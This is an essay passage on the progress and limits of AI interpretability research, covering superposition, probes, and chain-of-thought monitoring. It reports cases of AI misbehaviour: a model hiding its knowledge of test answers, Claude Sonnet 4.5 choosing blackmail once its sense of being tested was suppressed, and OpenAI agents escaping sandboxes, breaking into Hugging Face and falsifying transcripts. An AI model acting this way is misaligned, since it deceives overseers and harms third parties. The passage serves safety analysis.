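Amodei argues mostly from the field's record. For decades people assumed neural networks were inscrutable, but researchers made progress on image classifiers and then, after superposition blocked them for a while, on language models. A year before the essay, nobody could have followed a language model's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls the next obstacle insurmountable. It is a weaker reason to expect that obstacle to be overcome, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first.

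His own dates also suggest that interpretability is developing much too slowly. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, it will become something like an MRI scan for AI, able to diagnose problems in very advanced models. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier. One of his proposals was to restrict exports of AI chips to China, so that democracies could spend part of a one- or two-year lead on getting interpretability ready. Even a two-year lead would be shorter than the smallest gap between those dates. He would probably reply that the race isn't all or nothing, since every advance helps people find more problems.

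Anthropic set a nearer goal, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is well short of certification, because an auditor who finds most problems can still approve a dangerous model.

Anthropic's publications since then give a mixed picture. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview from September 2026, describes several cases from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model came across the answers to a test. A tool that translates activations into English indicated that the model planned to give the correct answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious, and the model then did so. This is very close to what Christiano wanted from transparency in 2018.

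In another case, Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when the model took overly aggressive actions. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been part of reasoning like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The researchers knew roughly what the features represented, but this wasn't enough to predict the effect of suppressing them.

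In January 2026 Amodei published another essay about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2026) remarked on how often it cites Claude's "constitution", the document of principles Anthropic uses in training, as a way to reduce the risks. But somebody still has to check whether the training worked, and Anthropic's system cards show that the company continues to judge this mainly by Claude's behaviour.

### The case that it is wider than people thought

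*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed list of what is missing. Its 29 authors include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so these doubts come from people who do this work.

Perhaps the most basic problem on the list is that current ways of decomposing a network, or dividing it into parts that people can study separately, lack solid theoretical foundations. Someone reverse engineering an ordinary program knows that it has functions and variables, because programmers write programs that way, but nobody knows what the corresponding parts of a neural network are. *Zoom In* proposed in 2020 that features were the fundamental unit of neural networks. Five years later, specialists still listed the choice of unit as an open problem.

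Hendrycks and Hiscott think the problem is more fundamental than unfinished theory. They blame the assumption that people can explain a model this complex by reducing it to small mechanisms, and would prefer to start from large-scale patterns in its activity. Similarly, meteorologists can forecast a storm from pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules.

The claim that interpretability research has failed to provide insight is too strong, because researchers learned something about how a model works from the Dallas experiment. It is more convincing as a judgement about practical tasks, where DeepMind's simple probes have been more useful than its sparse autoencoders. But probes also read a model's internals, so the dispute is partly about which kind of interpretability to pursue.

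Chris Potts of Stanford University answers a more general version of the objection in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. On this view, faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are useless to people. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still working to understand.

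This is a fair response to the claim that interpretability is hopeless. It does less to answer worries about pace, because biologists have studied cells since the seventeenth century and still have a lot to learn, while AI companies release new models every few months.

### One check among several

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to see it as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, or even the only one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains that he changed his mind because current tools miss too much for a scan that finds nothing wrong to be reassuring. Studying behaviour isn't reliable either, since a deceptive model might behave well whenever it is being tested. Nanda therefore treats interpretability as "just one among several reasonable methods", which he thinks developers should use together.

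How much a second method helps depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal scan misses 50%. If the errors are independent, the two methods together miss only 10%. If every dangerous model that passes the behavioural tests also passes the scan, they still miss 20%.

Amodei writes in a footnote that, to keep interpretability methods independent, developers should treat them like a hidden test set, the examples held back from training to check whether a model has learned. Developers should not train on what the tool shows. They should also avoid using it too often to decide how to change the training, because that would gradually leak information about the test as well. This is a much more cautious position than *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* took in 2018.

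Some evidence suggests that internal tools can find what behavioural tests miss. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an employee who was about to have it weakened, but never did. Anthropic then used the Jacobian lens, which looks for the directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, and found that the model was representing the scenario as fake. When the researchers suppressed every such concept they could find, the model chose blackmail in 7% of cases, so the original 0% was too reassuring. But 7% may not be the true rate either, because the researchers may have missed some of the model's suspicion or disrupted something else. For a typical concept, the part of the model's activity that the lens can read accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

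One commenter on Nanda's post thought that academic tests might understate the value of internal tools. Companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, while the models in auditing games have had much less of this training. Internals might therefore be more trustworthy than outputs in real products, even if questioning the model works just as well in the laboratory. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that this effect outweighs the difficulty of interpreting larger models.

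Another reply to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* came from someone who works on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its developers. They agreed that people had overemphasized interpretability, but thought Nanda relied too heavily on monitoring written reasoning, because future models may reason in a form people can't observe.

### Was superposition the right explanation?

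The best-known obstacle in the field may have resulted partly from a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued that he and Olah had misread the network they studied together.

*Zoom In*'s example of superposition was a car feature spread over dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. The neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts also has a simpler explanation. Cammarata thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026).

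He also tested the idea by retraining InceptionV1 with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but between 99% and 100% were in the retrained version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of room, the small ones should have done so the most. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

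That is strong evidence against superposition as the main explanation for InceptionV1's confusing neurons. In language models, preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools changed between the two studies, and Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

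Other researchers have found some support for returning to neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented related concepts.

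*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that a language model needs only a small share of its neurons for each token. Keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons and setting the rest to zero raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same limit on the error to compare 23 models. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, and an inspector would have far more to read even if every neuron were perfectly clear.

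Reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed. Newsroom America reports that Potts considered it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%.

Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%. A person might be able to describe what most neurons do while understanding almost nothing about how thousands of them together produce a plan. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

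The inputs used to test the descriptions also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations and in future models. A description that works on ordinary text may not help in those cases. Outsiders also can't check whether Goodfire's results apply to the unpublished designs of the leading companies.

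### Do new unknowns count as progress?

Olah and colleagues' 2020 proposal of superposition made the problem look harder. But if superposition exists, it was already there in 2017, when nobody studying InceptionV1 had thought to look for it. Such a discovery changes estimates of the gap but not its size. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues' long list of problems doesn't show that researchers knew more in 2016, when *Concrete Problems* asked a single question.

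A newly discovered unknown is useful if it is real and gives people something to try. Superposition clearly gave people something to try, since it led to the study of toy models and then to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata's results cast doubt on whether it is real, at least in the network where the idea became famous. If they hold up for language models, researchers will have spent several years trying to separate features that were much less mixed together than they believed. But researchers have produced superposition in small networks, so the question is how much of it large ones contain.

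A better way to measure the gap than counting open problems would therefore be to test whether people who examine a model's internals can predict its behaviour more accurately than people who don't. By that measure, the shark and baseball example was a small success in 2019, and the results of Karvonen and colleagues in 2026 were a disappointment. Counting features is also a poor measure, because a sparse autoencoder will return a large dictionary whether or not the model uses those features.

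### Did the target move?

Olah complained in 2019 that critics set a harder test after each success. The systems have changed since then. Cammarata and colleagues now study language models with trillions of weights, and companies use such models as agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks.

But the safety research agendas were about systems far more capable than image classifiers. That target has hardly changed, and companies have built systems much closer to it.

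The broad safety agendas haven't changed much in how they place interpretability either. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a conference in April 2025, divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Interpretability isn't one of these main divisions. It also wasn't one of the five main problems in 2016, and DeepMind's 2018 scheme put it under assurance. However, specialists now have a detailed agenda of their own.

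Design choices can also make transparency harder to achieve. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in The Information that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far.

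Some people suggested that interpretability could take over if written reasoning stopped being useful. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts in alignment and interpretability replied that interpretability wasn't good enough yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had reached the same conclusion in January. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer designs that require models to write out long reasoning until interpretability methods can provide similar insight.

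People might also extract a model's knowledge and still not understand it. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to find solutions in the near future that physicists can't follow, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). Krenn hopes that other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, titled the opening part of his essay *An Alien Mind* "Intellect we don't fully understand".

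### Is the rest a matter of knowledge or adoption?

An incident in July 2026 involved both kinds of gap. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running at the time, which is a fairly plain example of an adoption gap.

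Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, then spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to edit or delete these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out having missed better ones. Evidence from the model's activations would have been very useful, but the investigators had no way to run the main model involved. Henry notes that the word "interpretability" never appears in METR's 91-page report.

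Henry thinks the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it, though he acknowledges that this is only part of the explanation. In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had written that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length, which describes this case well.

Amodei opposed requiring companies to scan their models, at least in 2025, because it wasn't clear what such a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. After the Hugging Face incident, one could add a rule that developers keep any model involved in a serious accident available to investigators. The investigators would then have the weights and could replay what the agents did, but would still need a method for working out why the agents did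 it.
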